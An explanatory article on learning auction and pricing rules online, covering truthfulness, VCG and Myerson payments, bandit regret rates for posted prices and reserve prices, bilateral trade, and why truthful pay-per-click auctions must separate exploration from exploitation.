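# Online learning of market mechanisms: exploration, incentives and reinforcement learning

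## What does it mean to learn a market's rules while the market runs?

Online learning of market mechanisms is the study of how an auctioneer, a shop or a platform can improve the rules of a market by running it. A mechanism is a rule that turns participants' reports into an allocation and payments. For example, when somebody types a query, a search engine applies a rule to advertisers' bids to decide which ads appear and what each advertiser owes. To choose a good rule, the search engine needs information it often lacks at the start, such as how often users will click on a new ad or how much advertisers would pay for a click. It can learn this from activity in the market, but some participants benefit if it learns the wrong thing.

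Learning a market mechanism online, meaning round by round with only the past rounds as a guide, requires two bodies of theory. Mechanism design, a branch of economics, studies which rules lead to good outcomes when all participants pursue their own interests. Its classical results mostly assume that the designer already knows the probability distribution of what buyers would pay. The second body of theory, from statistics and computer science, covers how to act well while still learning, but the data there usually come from a source with no stake in what is learned.

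### Rules under which honesty pays

A mechanism has an allocation rule, which determines who gets what, and a payment rule, which determines who pays what. In a second-price auction for a single item, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Sellers often add a reserve price, the lowest price at which they will sell. Suppose three bidders value a painting at 10, 7 and 3, and each bids her value. With a reserve of 5, the first bidder wins and pays 7. With a reserve of 8, she still wins but pays 8, because the reserve works like another bid. With a reserve of 12, nobody buys, and the seller loses a sale that would have benefited both sides.

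A mechanism is truthful, or incentive-compatible, if no participant can gain by misreporting. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that the second-price auction has this property whatever the other participants bid. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) gives the short proof. The bidder who values the painting at 10 wins if her bid exceeds a threshold, the highest of the other bids and the reserve, and she then pays that threshold. Bidding 13 instead of 10 changes her result only if the threshold lies between 10 and 13, and then she wins at a loss. Bidding 8 changes her result only if the threshold lies between 8 and 10, and then she misses a profitable purchase. Her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays if she does. In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid and gains nothing if she bids her full value, so bidders shade their bids below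 their values. With two bidders whose values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each bids half her value in equilibrium.

The auction is also individually rational, which means that a participant who reports truthfully is never worse off for taking part. A truthful winner pays at most her value, and losers pay nothing.

Researchers use "truthful" for guarantees of different strengths, and much in this field depends on which one a result establishes. In the second-price auction, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the others bid. A weaker guarantee is that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning it is best if the others are honest too. When chance is involved, honesty may be best for every random outcome or only on average. Some mechanisms are only approximately truthful, so a participant can gain a little, but not much, by lying.

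The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to more complicated allocations. It chooses the outcome with the highest total value and charges each participant the loss her presence causes the others. Suppose three advertisers want the two advertising positions on a page, where the upper position gets 100 clicks a day and the lower one gets 50.

| Advertiser | Value per click | Position | Value received | VCG payment |
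|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | upper | 1,000 | 500 |
| B | 6 | lower | 300 | 200 |
| C | 4 | none | 0 | 0 |

Without A, B would move up and receive 600, and C would take the lower position and receive 200, for a total of 800. With A present, B and C together receive 300, so A pays the difference of 500. Without B, C would take the lower position and receive 200, and A would stay where she is, so B pays 200. C pays nothing because she displaces nobody.

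Honesty is again a dominant strategy. A's net gain of 500 equals the total value of the chosen outcome, 1,300, minus the 800 that the others would have had without her. She cannot influence the 800, so she gains most when the mechanism maximises the true total, which an honest report lets it do. With a single item, the VCG payment reduces to the second-highest bid. One limitation that matters later is that the mechanism needs the click counts, here 100 and 50, to find the outcome with the highest total value.

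### Which allocation rules can be truthful

VCG handles complicated preferences but maximizes only total value. A designer with another aim, or one who cannot compute the best outcome, needs to know which other allocation rules allow honest reporting. When each participant's private information is a single number, such as a value per click, payments that make an allocation rule truthful exist if and only if the rule is monotone, meaning that a participant who raises her bid while the others keep theirs never gets less. Archer and Tardos proved this for dominant strategies and a wide class of allocation problems in *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents* (2001). Myerson had proved an earlier version for auctions of one object in *Optimal Auction Design* (1981), with truthfulness as an equilibrium in expectation over the other bidders' values.

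A small example shows why truthful bidding requires monotonicity. Suppose a rule gives an advertiser 80 clicks if she bids 4 and only 50 if she bids 6. If her true value is 4, she will bid truthfully only if the 30 extra clicks at the lower bid cost her at most 30 × 4 = 120. If her true value is 6, she will bid truthfully only if the same 30 clicks cost at least 30 × 6 = 180. No price meets both conditions, so the rule can't make truthful bidding optimal at both values.

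Monotonicity also pins down the payment, apart from a constant that the bidder cannot influence. Let x(z) be what a participant would receive if she bid z, with the other bids held fixed. If a bid of zero gets nothing and pays nothing, then a bid of b must pay

p(b) = b · x(b) − ∫₀ᵇ x(z) dz.

The integral adds up what she would have received at every lower bid. In the advertising example, A would get no clicks with a bid below 4, 50 clicks with a bid between 4 and 6, and 100 with a bid above 6. The integral up to her bid of 10 is 50 × 2 + 100 × 4 = 500, so she pays 1,000 − 500 = 500, the same as under VCG. This amounts to paying 4 each for the first 50 clicks and 6 each for the next 50, in both cases the lowest bid that would have won them. An honest participant's net gain equals the integral, which is never negative, so the mechanism is also individually rational.

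An auctioneer who knows the click counts can easily calculate this payment, but one who is still learning them may be unable to. If A had bid 5, the auctioneer would have shown different ads, seen different clicks and perhaps made different choices from then on, and the logs don't record clicks on ads that were never shown. Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins (2008), in *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms*, identified this missing information as an obstacle separate from the monotonicity requirement.

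### What the designer may not know

Click counts are an example of unknown quality, where the designer does not know how good the allocated item is. In the model of Babaioff and colleagues, each advertiser knows what a click is worth to her, but at the start neither she nor the auctioneer knows how likely users are to click on her ad. The auctioneer can learn this only by displaying the ad. Users have no stake in the auction, so they do not click or scroll past strategically. But advertisers know that their bids help decide which ads the auctioneer gets to observe.

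Participants' values are also unknown. A seller who meets one buyer at a time and believes that values are spread evenly between 0 and 10 should charge 5, which half of the buyers would accept, so revenue would average 2.5 per buyer. If values actually run from 0 to 20, the best price is 10, which earns an average of 5 per buyer, while a price of 5 earns 3.75. The evidence that would correct this mistake comes from the buyers' own bids and purchases. Online platforms have large amounts of this evidence. Nedelec and colleagues cite Yahoo, where engineers ran a large field experiment that used data from past auctions to set a reserve price for each search keyword.

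The designer may also not know how the market will change in response to the rule. A platform that sends every customer to its cheapest supplier may have no other suppliers left a year later. A seller whose low price clears its stock today has nothing left for buyers who would pay more tomorrow. In these cases, knowing today's qualities and values exactly would not be enough to decide what to do, because today's choice changes the conditions for later ones.

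### Bandit problems and the price of exploring

Bandit theory is the standard tool for learning unknown qualities and values. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and observes only the result of the option she chose. The name comes from slot machines, which are also called "one-armed bandits". *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses dynamic pricing as a running example, in which the options are prices, each round brings a new customer, and the reward is the price if the customer buys and zero otherwise. A sale at 8 also shows that the customer would have bought at 6, so pricing gives slightly more information than the basic bandit model. The learner must divide her rounds between exploration, which is choosing in order to learn, and exploitation, which is choosing what looks best on present knowledge. A seller who only exploits may try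 a price of 8 once, happen to meet an uninterested customer, and then sell at 3 forever, even if 8 would earn more on average.

Regret measures the damage. If the best option has average reward μ* and the learner's choice in round t has average reward μ(aₜ), her regret over T rounds is

R(T) = μ* · T − Σ μ(aₜ),

which is what she lost by not having known the best option from the start. In a market the same word can stand for different losses, depending on the benchmark. Regret in welfare counts lost total value, and payments drop out of it because one side's payment is the other side's receipt. Regret in revenue compares the seller's takings with those of, for example, the best fixed price. A third version compares the takings with what VCG would have collected had the designer known everything.

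The simplest remedy, explore-then-commit, tries every option N times, then plays the best performer for all remaining rounds and stops learning. With two options and rewards between 0 and 1, the learning phase adds at most N to regret. The estimates are then off by on the order of √(log T / N), so every later round can lose about that much, and total regret is roughly N + T · √(log T / N). Increasing N raises the first term and lowers the second. The two balance when N is about T^(2/3), so regret also grows as T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor.

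An algorithm does better if it uses its results so far to decide what to explore. UCB (upper confidence bound) gives each option an optimistic estimate, which is its average reward so far plus a margin of √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of times the algorithm has tried that option, and picks the option with the highest estimate. Suppose T is 1,000,000. An ad with a 5% click rate over 10,000 displays has a margin of about 0.053 and an estimate of 0.103. An ad with a 3% rate over 2,500 displays has a margin of about 0.105 and an estimate of 0.135, so the algorithm displays the second ad. Each display shrinks that ad's margin, so if the ad really is worse, the algorithm eventually stops displaying it.

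Slivkins presents a short argument for the guarantee. With high probability, every true average lies within its margin. The option that UCB picks then has an optimistic estimate at least as high as the true average of the best option, so it falls short of the best by at most twice its margin. Because the margin shrinks with more trials, an option that the algorithm has tried many times cannot be much worse than the best. Adding up the losses gives regret that grows as T^(1/2), again up to a logarithmic factor. No algorithm can improve on T^(1/2) in the worst case. Telling apart two options whose averages differ by ε takes on the order of 1/ε² trials. If ε is about 1/T^(1/2), the learner runs out of rounds before she can be sure which is better, and by then she has lost around ε · T = T^(1/2).

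Ignoring constants and logarithms, a learner whose total loss grows as T^(1/2) loses 1,000 over a million rounds, an average of 0.001 per round. If her loss grows as T^(2/3), she loses 10,000, or 0.01 per round, and would need a billion rounds to bring the average down to 0.001. An ordinary learner can get the slower growth by using UCB, which is hardly more complicated than explore-then-commit. An auctioneer may not have that option, because Babaioff and colleagues proved that certain truthful auctions must separate exploration from exploitation, which makes their loss grow as T^(2/3).

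Bandit models of this kind assume that today's choice does not affect tomorrow's options. When it does, the usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action gives a reward and changes the state in which the next action is taken. For a shop, the state might be the remaining stock, the action a price, and the reward the day's revenue. A policy assigns an action to each state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest total reward over time, usually with later rewards discounted. If the designer knows how states change and what rewards follow, she can compute the best policy by dynamic programming. Reinforcement learning instead uses observed transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Rawat (2026) writes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that these methods can handle problems that are too large for exact computation,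 or where a simulator is easier to build than a full model, but they converge more slowly and can settle on a poor policy without any warning sign.

### When today's report sets tomorrow's price

On their own, these learning methods don't account for someone feeding them false data. Huh and Kandasamy (2024), in *Nash Incentive-compatible Online Mechanism Learning via Weakly Differentially Private Online Learning*, illustrate the problem with a posted price. A seller with unlimited copies of a digital good sets a hidden price. Buyers report their values, and everyone whose report exceeds the price gets a copy and pays that price. In a single round, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, as in a second-price auction, because a buyer's report determines whether she gets the good but doesn't affect the price she pays.

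Suppose the same buyer now returns for ten rounds, with a value of 10 each time. The seller opens at a price of 6, then tries to learn from the buyer by charging 80% of her latest report. If she reports honestly, she gains 4 in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, when the price is 8, for a total of 22. If she always reports 5, she misses the first sale, but the price drops to 4 and she gains 6 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 54. The seller then earns 36, compared with 78 if she is honest. The buyer would gain even more by reporting a value below 5.

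Each round is still truthful on its own, but the learning rule links the rounds, so a report that costs the buyer 4 today gets her a discount of 4 in every later round. Whether the lie is worth it depends on how much she cares about those later rounds, which is the central quantity in models of patient buyers. A private customer who buys once on eBay has no reason to lie. In display advertising, Nedelec and colleagues note, a few companies bid on behalf of many advertisers and meet the same seller billions of times a day, so they have a strong reason to. More data does not help a seller facing such buyers, because each additional report of 5 makes the seller more confident in the wrong value.

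## How fast can prices be learned when every participant appears only once?

The buyer who reported 5 instead of 10 profited because she kept coming back. A buyer who appears only once has no later price to influence, so she accepts any price below her value and refuses any price above it. The seller can therefore trust every answer, but learns little from each one and may lose a sale to get it.

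### Posting a price to each new buyer

Robert Kleinberg and Tom Leighton studied this situation in *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* (2003). According to the citation for the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award*, it was the first paper to consider regret minimization in mechanism design. A seller with unlimited copies of a good, such as a song, meets T buyers one after another. She offers each buyer a price between 0 and 1 and sees only whether the buyer accepts.

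Kleinberg (2005), in *Online Decision Problems with Large Strategy Sets*, gives the full results and explains why the seller posts a price before the buyer responds. When buyers arrive one at a time, a truthful mechanism must base each buyer's price only on what earlier buyers did, so the seller may as well announce the price before the buyer decides. Buyers then need not reveal, or even work out, exactly what the good is worth to them. The benchmark is the revenue from the best single price, chosen with every buyer's value known. The seller's regret, or shortfall from this benchmark, is roughly what the seller should be willing to pay for market research.

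The easiest case is when all buyers share a single unknown value. Binary search finds that value with the fewest offers, but other methods lose less revenue. Suppose the value is 0.5 and there are a million buyers. The first buyer accepts 0.5, and the seller then tries 0.75, 0.625 and so on, getting 19 refusals before she knows the value to within a millionth. Each refusal loses a sale worth 0.5, for a total of 9.5, while a sale at slightly below 0.5 would have lost almost nothing.

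Kleinberg and Leighton's cautious search exploits this asymmetry. The seller raises the price in equal steps until a buyer refuses, then returns to the last accepted price and starts again with the step length squared, so the steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. In the example, she hears one refusal in each of six phases and loses 3.5 in all, including 0.5 on an opening offer of zero. Each phase after the first starts with an interval as long as the previous step, which is the square root of the new step. If the new step is 1/256, the interval has length 1/16, so there are at most 16 accepted offers, each losing at most 1/16. Accepted offers therefore cost at most 1 per phase, and the refusal costs at most 1 more. Squaring the number of buyers doubles the number of refusals in a binary search but adds only one phase to the cautious search. The cautious search's regret therefore grows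 as log log T, the slowest growth any pricing strategy can achieve.

### The price grid

At the other extreme, the buyers' values may be any sequence, even one designed to defeat the seller's method, as long as it doesn't depend on her random choices. The seller can restrict herself to K equally spaced prices, treat them as the options in a bandit problem, and run Exp3, an algorithm that picks options at random and shifts probability towards those that have done well. Exp3 doesn't require rewards to come from a fixed distribution.

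A seller who uses a grid of K prices loses revenue in two ways. First, the best price may fall between grid points. If the best price is 0.537 and the grid has steps of 0.01, everyone who would pay 0.537 would also pay 0.53, so the seller loses at most 0.01 per buyer. Over T buyers, this loss is at most T/K. Second, the seller loses about √(TK), ignoring constants and logarithms, while learning which of the K prices is best. With a million buyers, the two losses compare as follows.

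| Prices on the grid | Loss from gaps, T/K | Loss from learning, √(TK) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 3,162 | 103,162 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,623 | 32,623 |

The two losses balance when K is T^(1/3), and regret then grows as T^(2/3). Kleinberg shows that this is the best possible rate with an example in which every price earns the same on average, except in one interval of width 1/K, where revenue is higher by about 1/K. Detecting a difference that small takes around K² offers, and there are K intervals to check, so the search takes about K³ offers. If K is T^(1/3), the seller runs out of buyers before she finds the interval, and she loses about 1/K on most of them.

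When values come from a fixed distribution, the seller can often do much better. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a price of p earns p(1 − p) on average, which peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. A price of 0.53 earns 0.2491, so missing the best price by 0.03 loses only 0.0009, the square of 0.03. Whenever the revenue curve has a single rounded peak like this one, a grid of K prices loses about T/K² to its gaps instead of T/K. Learning also loses less revenue, because prices far from the peak are clearly worse and UCB soon drops them. A price k steps from the peak falls short by about (k/K)². UCB has to offer it to roughly log T / (k/K)⁴ buyers to rule it out, losing about K² log T / k² in total. Over all the prices, this adds up to about K² log T. The two losses balance when K is about (T/log T)^(1/4), and regret grows as T^(1/2), up to a logarithmic factor. For a million buyers, ignoring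 the logarithm, about 32 prices are enough and each loss is about 1,000.

Kleinberg also proved that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T^(1/2), even when the revenue curve has a rounded peak. In his family of demand curves, offers near the best price hardly help the seller tell the curves apart, so the seller has to lose revenue on other offers to do so.

Kleinberg concludes that the gap between T^(1/2) and T^(2/3) is mainly due to the shape of the demand curve. Random values alone do not guarantee the faster rate, because the hidden-interval example also works with random values if the revenue curve may have a sharp peak. Incentives play no part in the T^(2/3) rate, since every buyer here answers honestly.

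### Reserve prices in second-price auctions

A seller with several bidders gets more information from each sale. In *Regret minimization for reserve prices in second-price auctions*, Cesa-Bianchi, Gentile and Mansour (2015) study T auctions in which all bids are drawn independently from one unknown distribution. The seller sets a reserve price before each auction and afterwards sees only her revenue, which reveals the second-highest bid whenever that bid exceeds the reserve. Their algorithm's revenue regret against the best fixed reserve grows as T^(1/2), up to logarithmic factors. This holds for any distribution of bids, even if expected revenue as a function of the reserve has no rounded peak.

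The method works because a low reserve also provides information about higher ones. Suppose there are two bidders whose bids are independent and identically distributed, and the seller observes that the second-highest bid exceeds 0.6 in a quarter of auctions. Both bids exceed 0.6 in those auctions, so each must exceed it half the time, and at least one must exceed it in three quarters of auctions. The seller now knows how often a reserve of 0.6 would lead to a sale, although she has never set one. The same reasoning lets her estimate the whole revenue curve above her current reserve.

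As Nedelec and colleagues describe it, the algorithm combines cautious search with the confidence margins of UCB. It keeps the reserve fixed during each stage, then computes a margin of error around the estimated revenue curve, rules out reserves that are too low to be the best, and moves up to the lowest one that could still be the best. With high probability the reserve never passes the best one, so the data cover the best reserve throughout. After n auctions the margin is about 1/√n at all remaining reserves at once, so a finer set of candidate reserves adds almost nothing to the revenue lost while learning. Losses of about 1/√n per auction add up to about √T over T auctions.

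*Reserve price optimization in second-price auctions* (Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) allows arbitrary bids, rather than bids drawn from a distribution, but assumes that the seller observes the highest bid as well as her revenue. If the top bids are 0.7 and 0.5 and the reserve was 0.3, she can work out that a reserve of 0.6 would have earned 0.6 and a reserve of 0.8 nothing. A version of Exp3 that uses this information, and occasionally sets the reserve to zero to learn what every reserve would have earned, also achieves regret of order T^(1/2) up to a logarithmic factor. Plain Exp3 on a price grid would achieve only T^(2/3).

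### When both sides of the market are new

In the bilateral trade problem, a seller owns an item, a buyer may want it, and a platform decides whether they trade and at what prices. The seller and the buyer each have a private value for the item. In ride-sharing, for example, drivers are the sellers and riders are the buyers. If the seller values the item at 1/3 and the buyer at 2/3, a trade creates a gain of 1/3.

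Ideally, every pair that could gain from trading would do so, but keeping reports honest would then cost the platform money. As in the auctions of the previous section, a truthful buyer must pay the lowest report at which she would still get the item, which here is the seller's 1/3. Likewise, the seller must receive the highest report at which she would still sell, which is the buyer's 2/3. The platform collects 1/3, pays out 2/3 and loses 1/3. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, in general, no mechanism can guarantee every worthwhile trade, honest reports, willing participation and no subsidy all at once, even if honesty only has to be an equilibrium and the platform only has to break even on average.

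With posted prices, some beneficial trades don't happen. The platform names a price to each side before hearing from either, and the item changes hands if both accept. Honesty is again a dominant strategy, since nobody's answer affects the price she faces. Posting a single price of 0.5 to both sides never loses the platform money, but it misses a trade between a seller who values the item at 0.1 and a buyer who values it at 0.4. In their survey in ACM SIGecom Exchanges (2026), Martino Bernasconi and Federico Fusco explain that, for any mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy, keeps participation voluntary and uses no subsidy, some single posted price creates at least as much value for every pair. They therefore measure regret in gain from trade against the best fixed price rather than the unattainable ideal.

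*A Regret Analysis of Bilateral Trade* (Cesa-Bianchi et al., 2021) began the study of regret in this problem. A new seller and buyer arrive in each round, so nobody has a reason to lie, but learning can still fail completely. Regret is then linear, so the platform keeps losing a constant amount per round however long it runs.

A platform that sets prices for a buyer and a seller never sees the gain from trade it is trying to maximize. If both accept a price of 0.5, the seller's value may be 0 and the buyer's 1, for a gain of 1, or both values may be 0.5, for a gain of 0. One-bit feedback shows the platform only whether a trade happened, while two-bit feedback shows each side's answer. *Bilateral Trade* (2021) proves that one bit is not enough to learn the best price if the platform must post the same price to both sides, because two markets can produce trades equally often at every price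 and still have different best prices. Two bits are enough for regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds, but only if the two values are independent draws from fixed distributions that don't concentrate around particular points.

The second reason is bunching. Suppose the seller's and buyer's values in each pair are equally likely to be (0, x) or (x, 1), for some x very close to 0.5. A price of exactly x lets every pair trade, for an average gain of about 0.5. Any other price between 0 and 1 lets only about half of the pairs trade, for an average gain of about 0.25. No grid of prices will reliably contain x.

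Relaxing the budget rule helps with both problems. Under the weaker per-round rule, the platform may charge the buyer more than it pays the seller but never less. A gap between the prices can only prevent trades, but it lets the platform measure the gain from trade. To test a price p, the platform flips a coin that comes up heads with probability p. On heads, it offers the seller a random price between 0 and p and the buyer p. On tails, it offers the seller p and the buyer a random price between p and 1. Suppose p = 0.5, the seller's value is 0.2 and the buyer's is 0.9. They trade with probability 0.6 on heads and 0.8 on tails, so the overall probability is 0.7, which equals the gain from their trade (0.9 − 0.2). The frequency of trades in these tests therefore estimates the gain at p from a single bit per round. If values don't bunch together, the platform can use this test on a grid of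 prices, and regret grows as T^(3/4). With a million rounds, it would divide them into about 1,000 blocks and test each of 32 prices once per block.

When values do bunch, the platform must be allowed to lose money in some rounds. *No-Regret Learning in Bilateral Trade via Global Budget Balance* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) requires only that it break even over the whole run. It can then pay the seller slightly more than it charges the buyer, say 0.52 against 0.49. If x lies between those prices, all the pairs in the example trade, and the platform loses 0.03 on each. The algorithm first posts profitable prices until it has built up a fund of about T^(3/4), then spends the fund on these small subsidies. A long first phase does little harm, because profitable prices would earn a reasonable share of any large total gain that a fixed price could achieve. A slow-growing fund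 is therefore a sign that there was little gain to miss.

The table shows how the best guaranteed regret in gain from trade grows under each rule, ignoring logarithmic factors. "Full feedback" means the platform learns both values after each round.

| Budget rule | One bit, one distribution without bunching | One bit, arbitrary values | Full feedback, arbitrary values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same price to both sides | linear | linear | linear |
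| No loss in any round | T^(3/4) | linear | linear |
| No loss over the whole run | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |

With arbitrary values, even full feedback doesn't help unless the platform can move money between rounds. Under the most lenient rule, Bernasconi and colleagues ruled out only rates below T^(5/7), leaving open whether T^(3/4) was the best possible. According to Bernasconi and Fusco, two later papers independently proved that T^(3/4) is the best possible rate. An outside subsidy would improve it. Ignoring constants, a platform that can lose about 139,000 over a million rounds cuts its regret from about 32,000 to 19,000, but a larger subsidy doesn't improve the rate further.

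Learning is much faster if values are determined by features the platform can observe, such as the length of a ride and the time of day. When each side's value is a fixed but unknown weighted sum of d such features, and the platform sees both sides' answers, regret in gain from trade depends on d but not on T. For profit, regret grows only as d · log log T, much as it does with identical buyers. *Contextual Online Bilateral Trade* (2026) adapts these methods to one-bit feedback, but slightly breaks the per-round budget rule.

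### Which results need participants not to return

The regret guarantees above rely on honest answers, but a participant who expects to come back may not answer honestly. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) notes that Kleinberg and Leighton assume a different buyer in each round. Their cautious search would be easy to exploit if the identical buyers were one person. With a value of 0.7, she could refuse the second offer, 0.5, and give up a gain of 0.2. The seller would conclude that her value was below 0.5 and never charge that much again. Returning bidders could also bid low to keep a reserve price down, and a returning driver could refuse good fares to push up later ones. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) introduced strategic regret to measure what such behaviour costs a seller.

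The Myerson–Satterthwaite obstacle arises within a single round, so it applies whether or not participants return. The lower bounds on regret hold even if everyone is honest, because they come from how little a yes or no answer reveals.

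## Why must some truthful auctions separate exploration from exploitation?

In posted pricing, regret of T^(2/3) comes from the shape of the demand curve. Pay-per-click auctions can have the same rate, but because of advertisers' incentives. If advertisers always bid honestly, the auctioneer can run UCB and keep regret to about T^(1/2). But they bid honestly only if they face the right payments, and the auctioneer may never see the clicks she needs to calculate those payments.

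### The pay-per-click model

Babaioff and colleagues study k advertisers, each with one ad and a private value per click. Each advertiser submits a single bid before the first round. In each of T rounds, the auctioneer uses the bids and past clicks to choose one ad to show, then sees whether the user clicks. Advertisers pay after the last round. Regret is the welfare lost compared with always showing the ad with the highest value per click times click rate. An ad worth 10 per click with a 3% click rate creates 0.30 per display on average, so it beats an ad worth 6 with a 4% rate, which creates 0.24.

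Advertisers on real search engines can change their bids and pay as the auction goes along. In this model they bid once and pay at the end, which makes the auctioneer's task easier, so anything impossible in the model is also impossible when bids can change.

The model uses a strong form of truthfulness, defined using a table that records, for every ad and every round, whether the user would click if that ad appeared. The auctioneer sees only one entry per round. An auction is truthful in this model if bidding honestly is best for each advertiser, whatever the click table and the other bids. An advertiser therefore never regrets an honest bid, and she needs no beliefs about click rates to choose one. The guarantee holds even if click rates drift over time. The auction must also be "normalized", meaning that an advertiser pays between zero and her bid for each click.

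### A payment that depends on an unseen click

For a given click table, the payment formula from the first section still applies, so an advertiser pays her bid times her clicks, minus the integral of her clicks over all lower bids. To compute this payment, the auctioneer must work out how the whole run would have gone if the advertiser had bid less.

Two advertisers compete to show an ad in each of two rounds. A has a familiar ad and bids 10, while B has a new ad and bids 6. In round 1, the auctioneer shows the higher bidder's ad. In round 2, she shows the same ad again unless it was B's and got no click, in which case she switches to A's.

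A wins round 1. If users click on her ad in both rounds, any bid above 6 would have got her the same two clicks. If she had bid below 6, B's ad would have appeared first, and A's clicks would have depended on how B's ad performed.

| Would the user have clicked on B's ad in round 1? | A's clicks if she bids below 6 | A's clicks if she bids above 6 | A's payment at a bid of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 2 | 20 − (6 × 0 + 4 × 2) = 12 |
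| No | 1 | 2 | 20 − (6 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 6 |

The auctioneer never showed B's ad, so she cannot tell whether A owes 12 or 6, and either guess can make lying profitable. Suppose she charges 12 when the correct payment is 6. If A values a click at 10, A gains 8 by bidding honestly but would have gained 10 by bidding below 6 and getting one click for free. Suppose instead that she charges 6 when the correct payment is 12. If A values a click at 4, an honest bid gets no clicks, but a bid above 6 gets two clicks worth 8 for a payment of 6.

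Babaioff and colleagues call this the informational obstacle. Monotonicity holds here, because a higher bid never gets A fewer clicks. In the 2013 version of their paper, they describe later work that found a deterministic, monotone rule with the low regret of ordinary bandit algorithms. That rule would be truthful if the auctioneer could see the whole click table, so the loss comes from the missing information, not from requiring monotonicity.

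### Which rules avoid the obstacle

An allocation rule must meet two conditions to avoid the problem. First, it must be pointwise monotone, meaning that for every click table, an advertiser who gets a round at one bid also gets that round at any higher bid. Ordinary monotonicity concerns only her total clicks.

Natural learning rules often fail this condition. Suppose the auctioneer starts by estimating every ad's click rate at 1/2, then raises the estimate to 2/3 if the ad's first display gets a click and lowers it to 1/3 if it doesn't. Each round, the auctioneer shows the ad with the highest score, which is the bid times the estimate. B bids 6. If A bids 5, B's ad appears first. If it gets no click, its score falls to 2, and A's score of 2.5 wins round 2. If A bids 7, her own ad appears first. If it gets no click, its score falls to 2.33, and B's score of 3 wins round 2. By raising her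 bid, A gains round 1 but loses round 2. To calculate her payment at a bid of 7, the auctioneer would need to know whether her ad would have got a click in round 2, when B's ad was shown instead.

The second condition restricts the rounds from which the auctioneer learns. For a given click table, a round is influential if, for some bids, changing the click result in that round would change which ad appears later. A rule is exploration-separated if the bids don't affect which ad it shows in any influential round. Under such a rule, the auctioneer can't use the same round both to learn and to favour high bidders.

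Babaioff and colleagues proved that, with two advertisers, a deterministic, scale-free and non-degenerate allocation rule has payments that make the auction truthful and normalized if and only if the rule is pointwise monotone and exploration-separated. Scale-free means that multiplying all bids by the same number, as when converting dollars to cents, does not change the allocation. Non-degenerate means, roughly, that a small enough change in a bid does not change the allocation, which excludes rules that use a click only to break exact ties. The theorem holds whether the auctioneer wants to maximize welfare, revenue or anything else.

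The conditions are sufficient because they let the auctioneer compute A's payment from clicks she has already seen. To do this, she replays the run with a lower bid from A. The influential rounds show the same ads in the replay, so she has seen every click that affects later choices. By pointwise monotonicity, A can only lose rounds by bidding less, so the auctioneer also saw every click A gets in the replay.

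To see why separation is necessary, suppose that a round t is influential but its ad depends on the bids. Then there are bids at which B's ad appears in round t and whether the user clicks on it decides who gets some later round. Because only the ratio of the two bids matters, A can take round t from B by raising her bid far enough. Her payment at that higher bid depends on what she would have got at every lower bid. Over some range of those lower bids, whether she would have got the later round depends on whether the user would have clicked on B's ad in round t. Pointwise monotonicity ensures that wherever this click changes who gets the later round, it favors the same advertiser, so the effects cannot cancel out. A's payment therefore depends on the click on B's ad if the user would have clicked on A's ad in the later round. But B's ad does not appear in round t at A's higher bid, so the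 auctioneer cannot observe whether the user would have clicked on it and cannot calculate the payment.

### What a separate exploration phase costs

The simplest exploration-separated auction has two phases. In the first, the auctioneer shows the ads in turn, free of charge, for N rounds, with N fixed in advance. In the second, she multiplies each advertiser's bid by the number of clicks their ad got in the first phase, and gives all remaining rounds to the advertiser with the highest score. The winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won for each click in the second phase.

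Suppose the ads of A and B were displayed equally often. A bids 10 and her ad got 30 clicks, while B bids 6 and her ad got 40. Multiplying bids by clicks gives A a score of 300 and B a score of 240, so A wins and pays 240/30 = 8 per click. Neither her own bid nor anything in the second phase affects this price. Bidding honestly is therefore a dominant strategy for the same reason as in a second-price auction.

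The regret follows from the explore-then-commit calculation in the first section, except that k ads now share the N exploration rounds. Each ad gets N/k displays, so its estimated click rate is off by about √(k/N), ignoring constants and logarithms. If values are at most 1, total regret is therefore about

N + T · √(k/N).

The two terms are equal when N^(3/2) = T · k^(1/2), or N = k^(1/3) · T^(2/3), and regret grows at the same rate. With eight ads and a million rounds, the auctioneer would explore for 20,000 rounds, displaying each ad 2,500 times. The estimates would then be off by about 0.02, which would add another 20,000 to regret over the whole run. With only 2,000 exploration rounds, the errors alone would add about 63,000. UCB's regret grows as √(kT), which is about 2,800 here.

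*Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (Chen, Feng and Zhao, 2026) applies the same design to procurement, where the participants are sellers with private costs. In its setting, an electricity operator must learn how useful each of n producers is in each of g conditions, such as different kinds of weather. The operator has n · g values to learn instead of k, so regret grows as (ng)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). A producer would lose money on a free trial, so the operator pays the highest possible cost to whichever producer it tries. The paper also gives a UCB version with regret of about T^(1/2), but it is only approximately truthful.

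### Why a cleverer rule cannot do better

Babaioff and colleagues proved that any deterministic exploration-separated rule has worst-case regret of at least order k^(1/3) · T^(2/3). The two-phase auction matches this bound up to logarithmic factors, so exploring more selectively within this class could reduce worst-case regret by at most those factors.

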